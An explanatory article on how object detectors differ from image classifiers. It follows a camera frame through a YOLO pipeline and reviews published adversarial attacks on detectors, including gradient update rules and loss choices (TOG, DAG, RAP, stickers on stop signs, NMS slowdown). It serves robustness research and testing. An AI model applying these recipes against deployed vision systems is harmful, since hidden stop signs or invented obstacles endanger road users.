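# Object detectors and image classifiers: how they differ, and where a detection pipeline can be attacked

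## What a classifier returns and what a detector returns

Object detection finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangle around each and names it. Carmakers use it to spot pedestrians and road signs, and it is also used in video surveillance, railway and aviation systems, medical imaging and factory inspection. Image classification is simpler because it assigns one label to the whole image. Research on fooling vision models began with classifiers, and *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) still describes detection as the less studied task. According to the paper, detection adds a location for every object, an output whose length varies from image to image, and further processing after the network to turn raw predictions into a final list. An attacker might try to influence any of these, but that does not by itself show that detectors are easier to fool.

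A frame from a camera behind a car's windscreen might show two cars, a person, a stop sign and a bicycle. An image classifier with K classes returns K scores for the whole frame, each between zero and one and together summing to one. It might give 0.62 to "car", 0.17 to "stop sign" and the rest to the other classes. The network's last step, a function called softmax, takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, so one class's score can rise only if others fall. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, point out that when an image contains several objects, a classifier gives only the class of the dominant one. The scores don't show how many cars there are or where the sign is.

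An object detector returns a list. For the same frame it could look like this (the numbers are invented), with x and y marking the top-left corner of each box in pixels:

| x | y | width | height | class | confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 310 | 220 | 140 | car | 0.94 |
| 700 | 325 | 96 | 64 | car | 0.88 |
| 905 | 280 | 48 | 130 | person | 0.81 |
| 1010 | 150 | 52 | 52 | stop sign | 0.77 |
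| 150 | 300 | 40 | 90 | person | 0.42 |
| 1105 | 340 | 90 | 60 | bicycle | 0.31 |

Five of the rows are right. The second "person" is a postbox.

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the correct answer for an image as J rows, one per object, where J is not known in advance. Some models give the centre of the box instead of a corner, and some add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. Software from Ultralytics, a company that develops the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, returns two opposite corners, then the confidence and a class number. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a default output of at most 300 detections with six values each. The YOLO26 family also includes classifiers, which put different final layers on the same backbone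 (the layers that turn pixels into features), so a classifier and a detector can share most of their network.

Classifiers and detectors handle an empty scene differently. A classifier's scores over K classes must sum to one, so the top class always gets at least 1/K, and even a photograph of a bare road or television static gets a label. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" class or threshold for rejecting low scores, though a developer can add either. A detector scores many candidate boxes separately and discards those below a confidence threshold. If no box passes, it returns an empty list, and J, the number of boxes returned, is zero. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) notes that some detectors can also label a box "background".

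An empty list is a normal output from a detector, and on an empty road it is the correct one. An attacker would want the same output when there is a stop sign ahead. From that list alone, downstream software cannot distinguish a missed sign from a road without one. Eykholt and colleagues observe that attacks on classifiers change only the label of an object already assumed to be present.

### Boxes, overlap and average precision

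A bounding box is a rectangle, described by four numbers, that a detector draws around an object. It shows where the object is, but not which pixels the detector relied on. *Out-of-the-box* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors, reports a search for small sets of pixels that account for each detection. In 62 percent of cases (5,437 images), part of the set lay outside the box. Protecting only the pixels inside a box would leave some of the pixels that account for the detection open to tampering.

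Researchers compare two boxes using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Suppose one box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200) and another from (110, 110) to (210, 210). Each covers 10,000 pixels. They overlap in a square 90 pixels on a side, which is 8,100 pixels, and together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,100 = 11,900. The IoU is 8,100 / 11,900, or 0.68, so a shift of ten pixels along each axis lowers the score by about a third. For a box only 20 pixels on a side, such as one around a distant sign, the same shift would leave 100 pixels of overlap out of 700, an IoU of 0.14.

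A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a box that a person drew. If two boxes land on the same car, only one counts as correct and the other is an error. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the list above has a precision of 5/6, or 0.83, and a recall of 1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the postbox, which was an error, but also the bicycle, which was correct, so precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 0.8.

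Average precision (AP) measures a detector's performance without fixing a confidence threshold. For one class, the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. These measures are convenient for ranking detectors, but they can hide how a particular product would behave. The frame above contains one real person. The correct "person" box has a confidence of 0.81 and the false one on the postbox has 0.42, so the detector reaches full recall before the threshold is low enough to include the false box, and AP for "person" on this frame is 1. A car using a threshold of 0.25 would accept both boxes and might brake for the postbox.

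Papers also name these metrics inconsistently. Lébé and colleagues report mAP@50, which requires an IoU of 0.5. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP for the YOLO26 models on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, where the convention is to average over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. This averaging gives the same detector a lower score. Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for the score averaged over IoU requirements and call the score at 0.5 "AP", even after averaging it over classes. Drops in mAP caused by an attack are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different conventions.

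### How attacks on a classifier work

An adversarial input is an image or physical object that someone has changed to make a model err or slow down. In the standard example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places such inputs at deployment time, after training. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

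The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It usually applies to each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some researchers cap the total change instead. Lébé and colleagues, for example, limit the square root of the summed squared changes, so their budget of 2 is in different units from a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

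Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for spending a per-pixel budget, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights. J is the loss, which training minimizes and which grows as the model's scores move away from y. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. The sign function keeps only that direction, up or down, and every pixel then moves by ε. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adapts the formula for this case by replacing y with t and the plus with a minus, so that the loss for t falls.

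Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why such small steps have an effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the total moves by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.12. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though more complex than a single sum, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

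Their measurements support this. On GoogLeNet, a classifier of ordinary photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label of an example image. On handwritten digits, they allowed changes of a quarter of the full brightness range, which are visible but leave the digits readable. A simple classifier then got 99.9 percent of the digits wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

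The method is a fairly weak baseline. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method's designers wanted speed and did not look for the smallest change that works. An attack that takes many small steps and clips the result to the same limit on the size of the change is more effective, so resisting only the one-step version is weak evidence that a model is robust.

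A classifier returns one set of scores, so an attacker has one obvious loss to raise. To use the same method against a detector, the attacker must first choose a target. Lébé and colleagues note that this can be the class, the location, the objectness or even the filtering that follows the network.

The formula also assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's behaviour, for instance by sending it images and reading its outputs. In an example from *Out-of-the-box*, a detector finds a cake that fills most of a picture, but blurring a few pixels outside its bounding box makes the detection vanish. A black-box attacker can also build the attack on a model they do have and hope it works on the target. Eykholt and colleagues designed a stop-sign poster to fool the detector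 YOLO v2, then tested it on video with another detector, Faster R-CNN. It fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9 percent of frames in the laboratory and 40.2 percent outdoors. Real attackers often have partial knowledge, such as a model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case, and regard black-box attacks as the most practical.

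An adversarial patch is a visible printed or pasted pattern confined to one region. Attackers can change the pixels in that region by any amount, so the limit is on the patch's area rather than on the change to each pixel. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign, and YOLO v2 failed to recognise the sign in 63.5 percent of outdoor frames.

That is an attack on integrity, because it makes the output wrong. An attack on availability makes the output late or missing. Nguyen and colleagues describe an availability attack that creates so many boxes for nonexistent objects that removing duplicate boxes takes too long for a real-time system to keep up.

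### Number of entry points and difficulty of attack

NIST's security glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The idea comes from conventional software, but some of the thinking applies well to detectors. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes direct entry points, which receive data from outside the system, from indirect ones, which receive it from another part of the system. The code that filters a detector's boxes is an indirect entry point in this sense, because it works on the network's output, which an attacker can influence by putting a sticker on a road sign.

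Manadhata and colleagues warn against simply counting such points, because some contribute more than others. They weight each point by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort needed to gain access to it. A function that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than one that runs without them. They add that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities.

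Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, use their attack surface measure only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of Windows or two file servers. A classifier and a detector do different jobs, so giving each a single number and ranking the one with the larger number as worse would not mean much.

People often confuse how many points an attacker can act on with how hard it is to succeed at each. For detectors, one may well help the attacker while the other hinders. YOLO v2, for example, scores 1,805 candidate boxes per image, and to hide a stop sign Eykholt and colleagues had to push the "stop sign" probability below the threshold in every one. A classifier has only a single set of scores to shift. But an attacker who would accept any error from the detector, such as one extra box or one wrong label, needs only one of the 1,805 boxes to go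 wrong.

The difficulty also depends on the conditions under which the attack has to work. Lu and colleagues found that tiny changes could make Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign in one fixed image. They needed large, obvious changes to make a pattern that kept working as the camera approached the sign. When they printed three such patterns and stuck them on a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally.

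## Tracing a frame through a detection pipeline

Suppose the camera behind the windscreen records frames of 1280 by 720 pixels and passes them to a YOLO26 detector. The frame with the two cars, the person, the stop sign, the bicycle and the postbox goes through several steps before other software receives a list of boxes. This section follows the stop sign, which covers a 52-by-52-pixel square in the camera's frame, with its top-left corner at (1010, 150). Other detectors use different image sizes and add or skip steps, but the order is much the same.

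### Resizing and padding

The network in this example takes an input of 640 by 640 pixels, so software first has to fit the frame into that square. Ultralytics' *GPU-Accelerated Preprocessing with NVIDIA DALI* gives the procedure for YOLO models. The software scales width and height by the same factor, the smaller of 640/1280 and 640/720, so objects keep their proportions. Here the factor is 0.5, which shrinks the frame to 640 by 360. The software then fills the missing 280 rows with grey (brightness 114 out of 255), 140 above and 140 below. Engineers call this letterboxing. The stop sign is now 26 pixels across and its top-left corner is at (505, 215), because 1010 × 0.5 = 505 and 150 × 0.5 + 140 = 215.

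The software then puts the colour channels in the order the network expects and divides every value by 255, so that all inputs lie between 0 and 1. These steps take 2 to 10 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, according to Ultralytics. The network itself may take no longer, since Jocher and colleagues report 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds on an Nvidia T4 graphics card, depending on model size.

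The grey rows make up 44 percent of the input. An attacker who can only change what the camera sees cannot change these rows, so *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) confines its simulated attack to the part of the input that shows the scene.

Processing so much grey is wasteful, so Ultralytics software by default pads the frame only to the smallest rectangle the network accepts, when the model format allows it. For this frame that is 640 by 384, with 12 grey rows above and 12 below. Models exported with a fixed input size still get the full square. For RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, Ultralytics software adds no padding and stretches the frame to fill the square, which would make the stop sign 26 pixels wide and 46 tall. Someone testing a product needs to know which method it uses, because each gives the network a different input.

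Classifiers also need resized images, but the usual method is different. *How Yolo11-cls resize preprocess works?*, a thread on the Ultralytics forum, describes shrinking the image until its shorter side fits and then cutting a square from the centre. On this frame, the square would run from x = 280 to x = 1000. The stop sign starts at x = 1010, so none of it would reach the classifier. An attacker can exploit the resizing step in either pipeline, but the same image may not work against both.

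### Producing 8,400 candidate boxes

A set of layers called the neck combines the backbone's features from several scales. For a 640 by 640 input, the result is three grids laid over the same picture. One has 80 × 80 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels. The others have 40 × 40 cells of 16 × 16 pixels and 20 × 20 cells of 32 × 32 pixels. That makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells, and the detector's final layers, its head, predict one candidate box for each. (With the minimal padding described above, there would be 5,040.)

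Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score per class. For the 80 COCO classes, Ultralytics gives the output as 84 numbers for each of 8,400 candidates, or 705,600 numbers per frame. A classifier with the same classes returns 80 numbers per frame.

The four box numbers are distances from the centre of the cell to the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box, measured in cell widths. One of the small cells on the stop sign is centred at (516, 228). If the network predicts 1.375, 1.625, 1.875 and 1.625 there, multiplying by the cell width of 8 pixels gives distances of 11, 13, 15 and 13 pixels. The box runs from (505, 215) to (531, 241), which fits the sign exactly. This step is called box regression, and a classifier has no equivalent step. If an attack raises the first number by 1, the left edge moves 8 pixels in the network's input and 16 in the camera's frame.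 In the coarsest grid, the same change would move it 64 pixels in the camera's frame.

YOLOv8 through YOLO11 predict each distance by assigning probabilities to 16 possible distances, from 0 to 15 cells, and taking the weighted average. This limits a box from the coarsest grid to about 960 pixels on a side. Jocher and colleagues dropped the method from YOLO26 because it made the head larger and could cut off big objects in high-resolution images. The change also removes a limit on how far an attacker could push the edge of a box, although they do not discuss that.

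YOLO detectors compute class scores with a sigmoid instead of the classifier's softmax. The sigmoid maps each raw score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so a candidate can score high on both "car" and "truck", or low on every class, as most candidates over empty road should.

Several cells usually cover the same object. The stop sign contains the centres of 12 cells across the three grids, and the nearer car contains about 160. Training also encourages duplicates, because the standard YOLO26 head counts up to ten candidates as correct for each object to give the network more examples to learn from. But an object less than 16 pixels across in the camera's frame shrinks to less than 8, and may contain no cell centre. Jocher and colleagues point out that with earlier training methods, the network then learned nothing from that object. YOLO26 treats such objects as larger when choosing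 which candidates to train on them, but keeps the true box as the target.

### Reducing the candidates to a list

In YOLO26, a candidate's confidence is its highest class score, and Ultralytics software discards candidates below 0.25 by default. Most of this frame is road, sky and padding, so most of the 8,400 candidates are discarded. Suppose 46 remain (an invented figure): 20 on the nearer car, 9 on the other car, 7 on the person, 5 on the stop sign, 3 on the postbox and 2 on the bicycle. To hide the stop sign at this step, an attacker has to push the confidence of all five of its candidates below 0.25.

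The list now has 46 boxes for six things. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, a paper on attacks that slow detectors down, set it out as a loop:

1. Start with the candidates that passed the confidence threshold and an empty list of results.
2. Move the candidate with the highest confidence to the results.
3. Compute the IoU between that box and every candidate still waiting.
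4. Delete each waiting candidate whose IoU is above a second threshold, the overlap threshold.
5. If any candidates are left, go back to step 2. Otherwise return the results.

Software normally applies this to each class separately, so a "car" box does not delete a "person" box in front of it.

Suppose a detector outputs three "car" boxes, each 100 pixels on a side. Box A has its top-left corner at (100, 100) and a confidence of 0.90. Box B is at (110, 110) with 0.85, and box C is at (120, 120) with 0.80. A and B have an IoU of 0.68, as do B and C. A and C are further apart and share 80 × 80 = 6,400 of the 13,600 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.47.

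With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the loop first moves A to the results. It then deletes B, which overlaps A by 0.68, and keeps C, which overlaps A by only 0.47. C is now the best remaining candidate, so it goes to the results too. The loop would have deleted C for overlapping B, but B is already gone. If all three boxes were on one car, the detector would report two cars.

If B's confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.91, the detector processes B first, deletes both A and C, and reports one car. A change of 0.06 in one score has changed the count, although no box has moved. The overlap threshold matters as much. At 0.7, the detector keeps all three boxes. Ultralytics software currently uses 0.5, but a demonstration on the Ultralytics website has used 0.70, so the same model can give different lists of detections depending on where it runs. A low threshold can also make the detector delete the box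 for a real car parked close to another.

NMS also takes more work when more boxes reach it. If no box deletes any other, the loop compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. That is 1,035 for 46 boxes and about 35 million for 8,400. Some attacks create large numbers of false boxes to increase this work.

In the example, NMS leaves six boxes, well under the software's default maximum of 300. Their coordinates still refer to the padded square. To map them back to the camera's frame, the software subtracts the 140 rows of padding from the vertical coordinates, then divides all the coordinates by 0.5. The stop sign's corners, (505, 215) and (531, 241), become (1010, 150) and (1062, 202), which match its position in the original frame.

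This last calculation is easy to get wrong. When developers resize frames in their own code, Ultralytics software has no record of the original frame size and returns coordinates in the padded square. A developer who forgets to convert them would place the stop sign near the middle of the road. According to the same documentation, one common padding function adds grey only at the right and bottom edges. If the conversion then assumes 140 rows at the top, every box ends up 280 pixels too high, and the stop sign's box falls outside the picture. Both mistakes can happen without an attacker, and a test that checks only the network's output would miss them.

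The finished list goes to other software. In a car, that software is often a multi-object tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next.

### The three-part training loss

Whether an attacker can move a box or lower its score depends on what the network learned during training. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, write the training loss of a detector as a sum of three parts:

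L = L_obj + L_box + L_class

Before computing it, the training software has to decide which candidates are responsible for which real object. A classifier needs no such step.

The objectness part of the loss, L_obj, trains the detector to predict whether each candidate contains any object. In YOLOv5 it is a cross-entropy loss. A candidate on the stop sign with a probability of 0.9 for "object" adds −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it would add 2.30. For a candidate on empty road, these two values are swapped.

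The box loss, L_box, measures how far a predicted box is from the true one. YOLOv5 starts from 1 minus the IoU and adds penalties for a misplaced centre and wrong proportions. If the true box is A and the network predicts B, the first term is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The centres are ten pixels apart along each axis, which adds a little under 0.01. The proportions match, so the total is 0.33. The class loss, L_class, penalizes wrong labels, much as a classifier's loss does.

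Not every detector keeps all three. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, and Wang and colleagues describe its objectness as part of the class scores. YOLO26 works the same way. A candidate over empty road should then get a low score for every class. The detector still has to distinguish objects from background, but it has no single score for this that a tester could read or an attacker could target.

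A white-box attacker can use the same losses to choose changes to the pixels. To make objects disappear, Chow and colleagues compute the objectness loss as if the correct answer were an empty list, then change the image to lower it. To create false objects, they raise that loss instead. To cause wrong labels, they lower the full loss, computed against a list of the true boxes with false classes.

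They also write that attack techniques for image classifiers "are not applicable" to detectors. That seems too strong, since their own method takes the many-step gradient attack from classifier research and replaces the classifier's loss with a detector's.

### Four ways to get from image to boxes

The walk-through above describes a one-stage detector with NMS, which predicts boxes and classes together in one pass and then removes duplicates. SSD, an early detector of this kind, and most YOLO versions follow this design but differ in details. For example, SSD adjusts a set of default boxes, while YOLOv8 and later versions predict distances from a cell's centre. In all of them, the attacker faces a dense set of candidates and a filter whose workload depends on what is in the image.

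Faster R-CNN (2015) is a two-stage detector. The earlier R-CNN used a separate algorithm to select up to 2,000 regions of the image and ran a neural network on each one. Faster R-CNN runs the backbone once on the whole image and uses a small network, the region proposal network, to find where objects might be. *DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, presents a tool that shows what happens inside Faster R-CNN. In their version, the backbone produces feature maps at five scales. The region proposal network uses these maps to score possible boxes for objectness and adjust their shapes, then passes on at most 1,000 proposals. The second stage scores each proposal, labels it, refines its box and returns at most 100 detections.

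This means the detector can miss an object at either stage. If no proposal covers the stop sign, the second stage never examines it, no matter how well it recognises stop signs. NMS also runs twice, once on the proposals and once on the final boxes. Chow and colleagues describe an attack, RAP, that targets the proposal network, and note that another, DAG, cannot be used on one-stage detectors because it needs proposals.

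Vellaichamy and colleagues traced three attacked images through these stages. In a picture of a kite, the attack produced scattered features all over the sky, the proposal network scored patches of sky as objects, and the detector reported several objects that were not there. In a picture of a train, the early features hardly changed, but the maps that adjust the boxes did, and the train kept its label but got a misplaced box. In the third picture, a bear kept its box but was labeled a dog. These examples show that one kind of pixel change can cause errors at different points in the same detector, but they were picked to illustrate a tool, so they don't show how often each failure happens.

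YOLOv10 introduced a one-to-one head to the YOLO series to avoid the need for NMS, and YOLO26 has one too. The network still produces 8,400 candidates, but training counts only one of them as correct for each object. For YOLO26, the training software shortlists seven candidates per object and keeps the best. Training teaches the network to give all the others low scores, including close neighbours on the same object. When the detector runs, the software takes the highest-scoring candidates, at most 300, and applies the confidence threshold without comparing boxes with each other.

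Learning from one candidate per object is harder than learning from ten. YOLO26 therefore trains two heads on the same backbone, the ordinary one-to-many head and the one-to-one head. Jocher and colleagues combine their losses as

L_total = α · L_one-to-many + (1 − α) · L_one-to-one

and lower α steadily during training, so that the one-to-one head counts for more towards the end. The result is a detector that has learned to avoid duplicates and has no fixed rule for deleting them. If an attack raises the score of a neighbouring candidate, no later step inside the detector will remove the extra box.

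DETR and its faster descendant RT-DETR start from a fixed set of queries instead of a dense grid. Each query is a set of numbers that the network refines layer by layer, using image features, until it describes one box and its class scores. RT-DETR has 300 queries, so it can never return more than 300 boxes. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with one query so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and the network learns to mark the unpaired queries as containing no object. This one-to-one pairing makes NMS unnecessary.

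Gu and colleagues point out that one-to-one and query-based detectors do a fixed amount of computation per frame, whatever the image shows. False boxes therefore can't slow the detector itself, though they can still create more work for the software that receives them.

### Designs in use in late 2026

YOLO26, released in January 2026, is the newest YOLO model from Ultralytics, which also recommends the older YOLO11 for stable production use. YOLO11 needs NMS, while YOLO26 needs it only when using its one-to-many head. Jocher and colleagues' June 2026 paper presents the NMS-free one-to-one head as the default. In September, version 8.4.142 made the one-to-many head the default for prediction, so users now have to select the one-to-one head themselves, according to Ultralytics' release notes, *New Release*.

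The reason was accuracy. Ultralytics reports that the one-to-many head scores 0.6 to 0.8 mAP points higher on COCO, for example 40.9 against 40.1 for the smallest model. Some users get NMS even if they ask to avoid it, because several formats for phones and embedded chips, including those for Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's processors, cannot run the one-to-one output and use the one-to-many head instead. A model exported with default settings contains no NMS. It returns the raw 8,400 candidates, and whoever installs it has to filter them. Knowing that a product uses YOLO26 therefore reveals little about how it removes duplicates, so an assessor has to ask which head it runs, what format it uses and who wrote the filter.

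Slow speed on small devices is no longer a good general objection to detectors without NMS. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that these detectors were still far from real-time speed on such devices, but Gu and colleagues later ran YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR with a simple tracker on an Nvidia Jetson board and stayed within 33 milliseconds per frame, not counting preprocessing. The remaining obstacles seem to be a small loss of accuracy and the limits of particular chips.

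Query-based detectors are current too. Ultralytics still lists RT-DETR as a supported model, and newer ones include D-FINE and RF-DETR. The next YOLO generation, YOLO27, may mix the designs. According to *What Is YOLO27?* by Roboflow, which develops the competing RF-DETR, the two smaller YOLO27 models will use NMS by default and the two larger ones will use queries. YOLO27 has no release date, so these plans could change.

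Faster R-CNN and SSD are absent from the Ultralytics list, which is a reason to be careful with older attack results, such as Chow and colleagues' tests of YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN. However, a vendor's list is weak evidence of what companies run, and older detectors can stay in products for years.

Some newer products fit none of the four designs. On 2 December 2026, Ultralytics (2026) launched vision-language models that find objects from a written description such as "person in a high-vis vest". The company promotes them mainly for labelling training images for ordinary YOLO models.

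### What detection adds to a classifier's pipeline

A detection pipeline uses a camera, resizing and a backbone, as a classifier does, and adds box regression, candidate filtering and coordinate mapping. The table follows the 1280 by 720 frame through a one-stage detector with NMS, using the full square input and the 80 COCO classes.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | In a classifier too? | What an attacker could alter |
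|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | 1280 × 720 frame | Yes | Objects, stickers or light in view |
| Resizing and padding | 1280 × 720 frame | 640 × 640 input | Resizing yes, usually with a crop instead of padding | Pixels that survive the resizing, but not the grey rows |
| Backbone and neck | 640 × 640 input | Three grids of features | Backbone yes | Features, through changes to the pixels |
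| Class scoring | Three grids | 80 scores for each of 8,400 candidates | Yes, but one set of scores per image | Labels and confidence |
| Box regression | Three grids | Four numbers for each of 8,400 candidates | No | Position and size of boxes |
| Confidence threshold | 8,400 candidates | 46 candidates in the example | Not normally | Which objects drop out and which false ones get through |
| NMS | 46 candidates | 6 boxes, and never more than 300 | No | Which boxes survive and how long filtering takes |
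| Coordinate mapping | Boxes in the padded square | Boxes in the camera's frame | No | Nothing directly through the image, but errors in a box carry over at twice the size |
| Tracker or other software | List of boxes | Tracks, warnings or braking | Other software yes, box tracking no | The number, position and timing of the boxes it receives |

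## Deciding what counts as a successful attack and how to measure it

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label. A detector outputs a list of objects, which can be wrong in several ways with different consequences. If a stop sign is missing from the list, a self-driving car may drive through a junction. If the list includes a vehicle that isn't there, the car may brake unnecessarily. Before measuring an attack, a tester has to decide which failures to look for and what counts as causing one.

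### Five kinds of failure

A detector can miss an object that is in view, invent one that is not there, or give a real object the wrong label. It can also label an object correctly but draw the box in the wrong place or at the wrong size, or return correct detections too late to be useful. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *TOG* that an attacker can target the existence, location or class of each object.

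These failures overlap when an evaluator counts them. Suppose an attack moves the stop sign's 52-pixel box 10 pixels right and 10 pixels down. Its IoU with the true box falls to 0.48. An evaluator who requires an IoU of at least 0.5 counts two errors, a missed stop sign and a false box. If the box moves only 8 pixels each way, the IoU is 0.56 and the evaluator counts no error.

### Choosing a loss for each failure

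The attacks by Chow and colleagues described earlier form a family called TOG, short for "targeted objectness gradient", and share one update rule:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π[x′ₜ − α · sign(∇L\*(x′ₜ, O\*; θ))]

Here x′ₜ is the image after t steps, starting from the original, O\* is the list of detections the attacker wants, L\* is the attacker's chosen loss, and α is the step size. Π limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε. The rule is the fast gradient sign method repeated many times, with a list of detections in place of a single label.

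Chow and colleagues take ten steps, with the limit on each pixel's change (ε) set to 0.031 and the step size (α) set to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are about 8 and 2 brightness levels out of 255. Four steps in the same direction bring a pixel to its limit, and further steps can only improve the pattern within that limit.

The minus sign brings the output closer to O\*, as in a targeted attack on a classifier, and a plus sign drives it away. The table lists the choice for each failure. TOG covers missed objects, invented objects, wrong labels and errors of any kind, and the row for misplaced boxes follows an attack called RAP.

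| Failure | Loss | List or values it is computed against | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | L_obj | An empty list | Down |
| Invented object | L_obj | An empty list | Up |
| Wrong label | L_obj + L_box + L_class | The detector's own boxes with false labels | Down |
| Misplaced or resized box | L_box | False positions and sizes | Down |
| Any error | L_obj + L_box + L_class | The correct list | Up |
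| Delay | None that measures time | No list | Scores of many candidates up, to give the filter more work |

With an empty target list, a candidate with objectness C adds −ln(1 − C) to the loss. The gradient of this term with respect to the candidate's raw score, before the sigmoid, is C. For an attack that hides objects, the gradient is therefore largest on confident candidates and shrinks as their objectness falls. An attack that invents objects starts with a gradient near zero on a candidate over empty road, but the gradient grows as that candidate's objectness rises.

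When the goal is a wrong label, the attack uses the objectness and box losses to keep the boxes in place and the class loss to change the labels. Chow and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the false label. When they used the detector's second choice for each object, it labeled a person as a dog and the person's bicycle as a horse. When they used its least likely choice, it labeled both as buses, with at least 95 percent confidence.

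For detectors without a separate objectness score, such as YOLOv8 and YOLO26, Nguyen and colleagues describe using the class confidence instead, lowering it to hide an object or raising it to create a false detection.

Even "TOG fabrication" has two definitions, so anyone who re-implements it has to choose between them. In their first report, Chow and colleagues invent objects by raising the full loss against the detector's output on the clean image, which also lowers the scores of the real objects. In their later paper, the attack raises objectness for every candidate, including those on real objects. The first version left YOLOv3 with 5.89 mAP on COCO, and the second left it with 1.46. The papers differ in other details, so the formula may not explain all of the gap.

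### DAG and RAP: attacking the region proposals

TOG works on one-stage and two-stage detectors, unlike DAG and RAP, the two older attacks mentioned earlier.

DAG treats each proposal as a small image to misclassify. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, give every proposal a false label and lower this sum:

L = Σₙ [f(true class of proposal n) − f(false class of proposal n)]

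Here f is the raw class score. Each step uses only the proposals that the detector still labels correctly, and the attack stops when none are left or after 150 steps. "Background" is one of the possible false labels, so DAG can also make objects disappear. The false labels for each image come from a random reshuffling of all the classes, which always assigns the "background" label to exactly one object class.

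Changing an image to attack a detector also produces new proposals, which the detector may label correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore relaxed the filter on proposals while computing the attack, raising its overlap threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of proposals rose from about 300 to about 3,000, so any new proposal would probably lie within a few pixels of one they had already attacked. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the attack reduced mAP from 69.14 to 5.92. When they shuffled the same perturbation at random, mAP fell only to 68.68, so the pattern mattered far more than the amount of noise.

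RAP attacks an earlier step. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, try to stop the region proposal network from finding objects and to spoil the boxes it does propose. They minimize

L = Σⱼ zⱼ [log sⱼ + (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)²]

where sⱼ is a proposal's objectness and the four Δ terms are the corrections that the network makes to its position and size. The switch zⱼ is 1 for proposals that overlap a real object and have a confidence above 0.4, and 0 for the rest. The logarithm rewards low objectness. The squares reward corrections close to τ, a false value that Li and colleagues set to 100,000.

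With such a large τ, a small change in one of the corrections alters the loss by about 200,000 times that change, while the same change in objectness alters it by at most 2.5 times. Unless the code rescales the terms, RAP is mostly an attack on the boxes. The scores are indirect evidence for this, since badly placed boxes would lower the score proportionally more under a stricter IoU requirement. Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone fell from 59.2 to 5.1 mAP at an IoU requirement of 0.5, and from 47.3 to 3.1 at 0.7. It kept 8.6 percent of its score at 0.5 and 6.6 percent at 0.7, and the four other versions of Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern.

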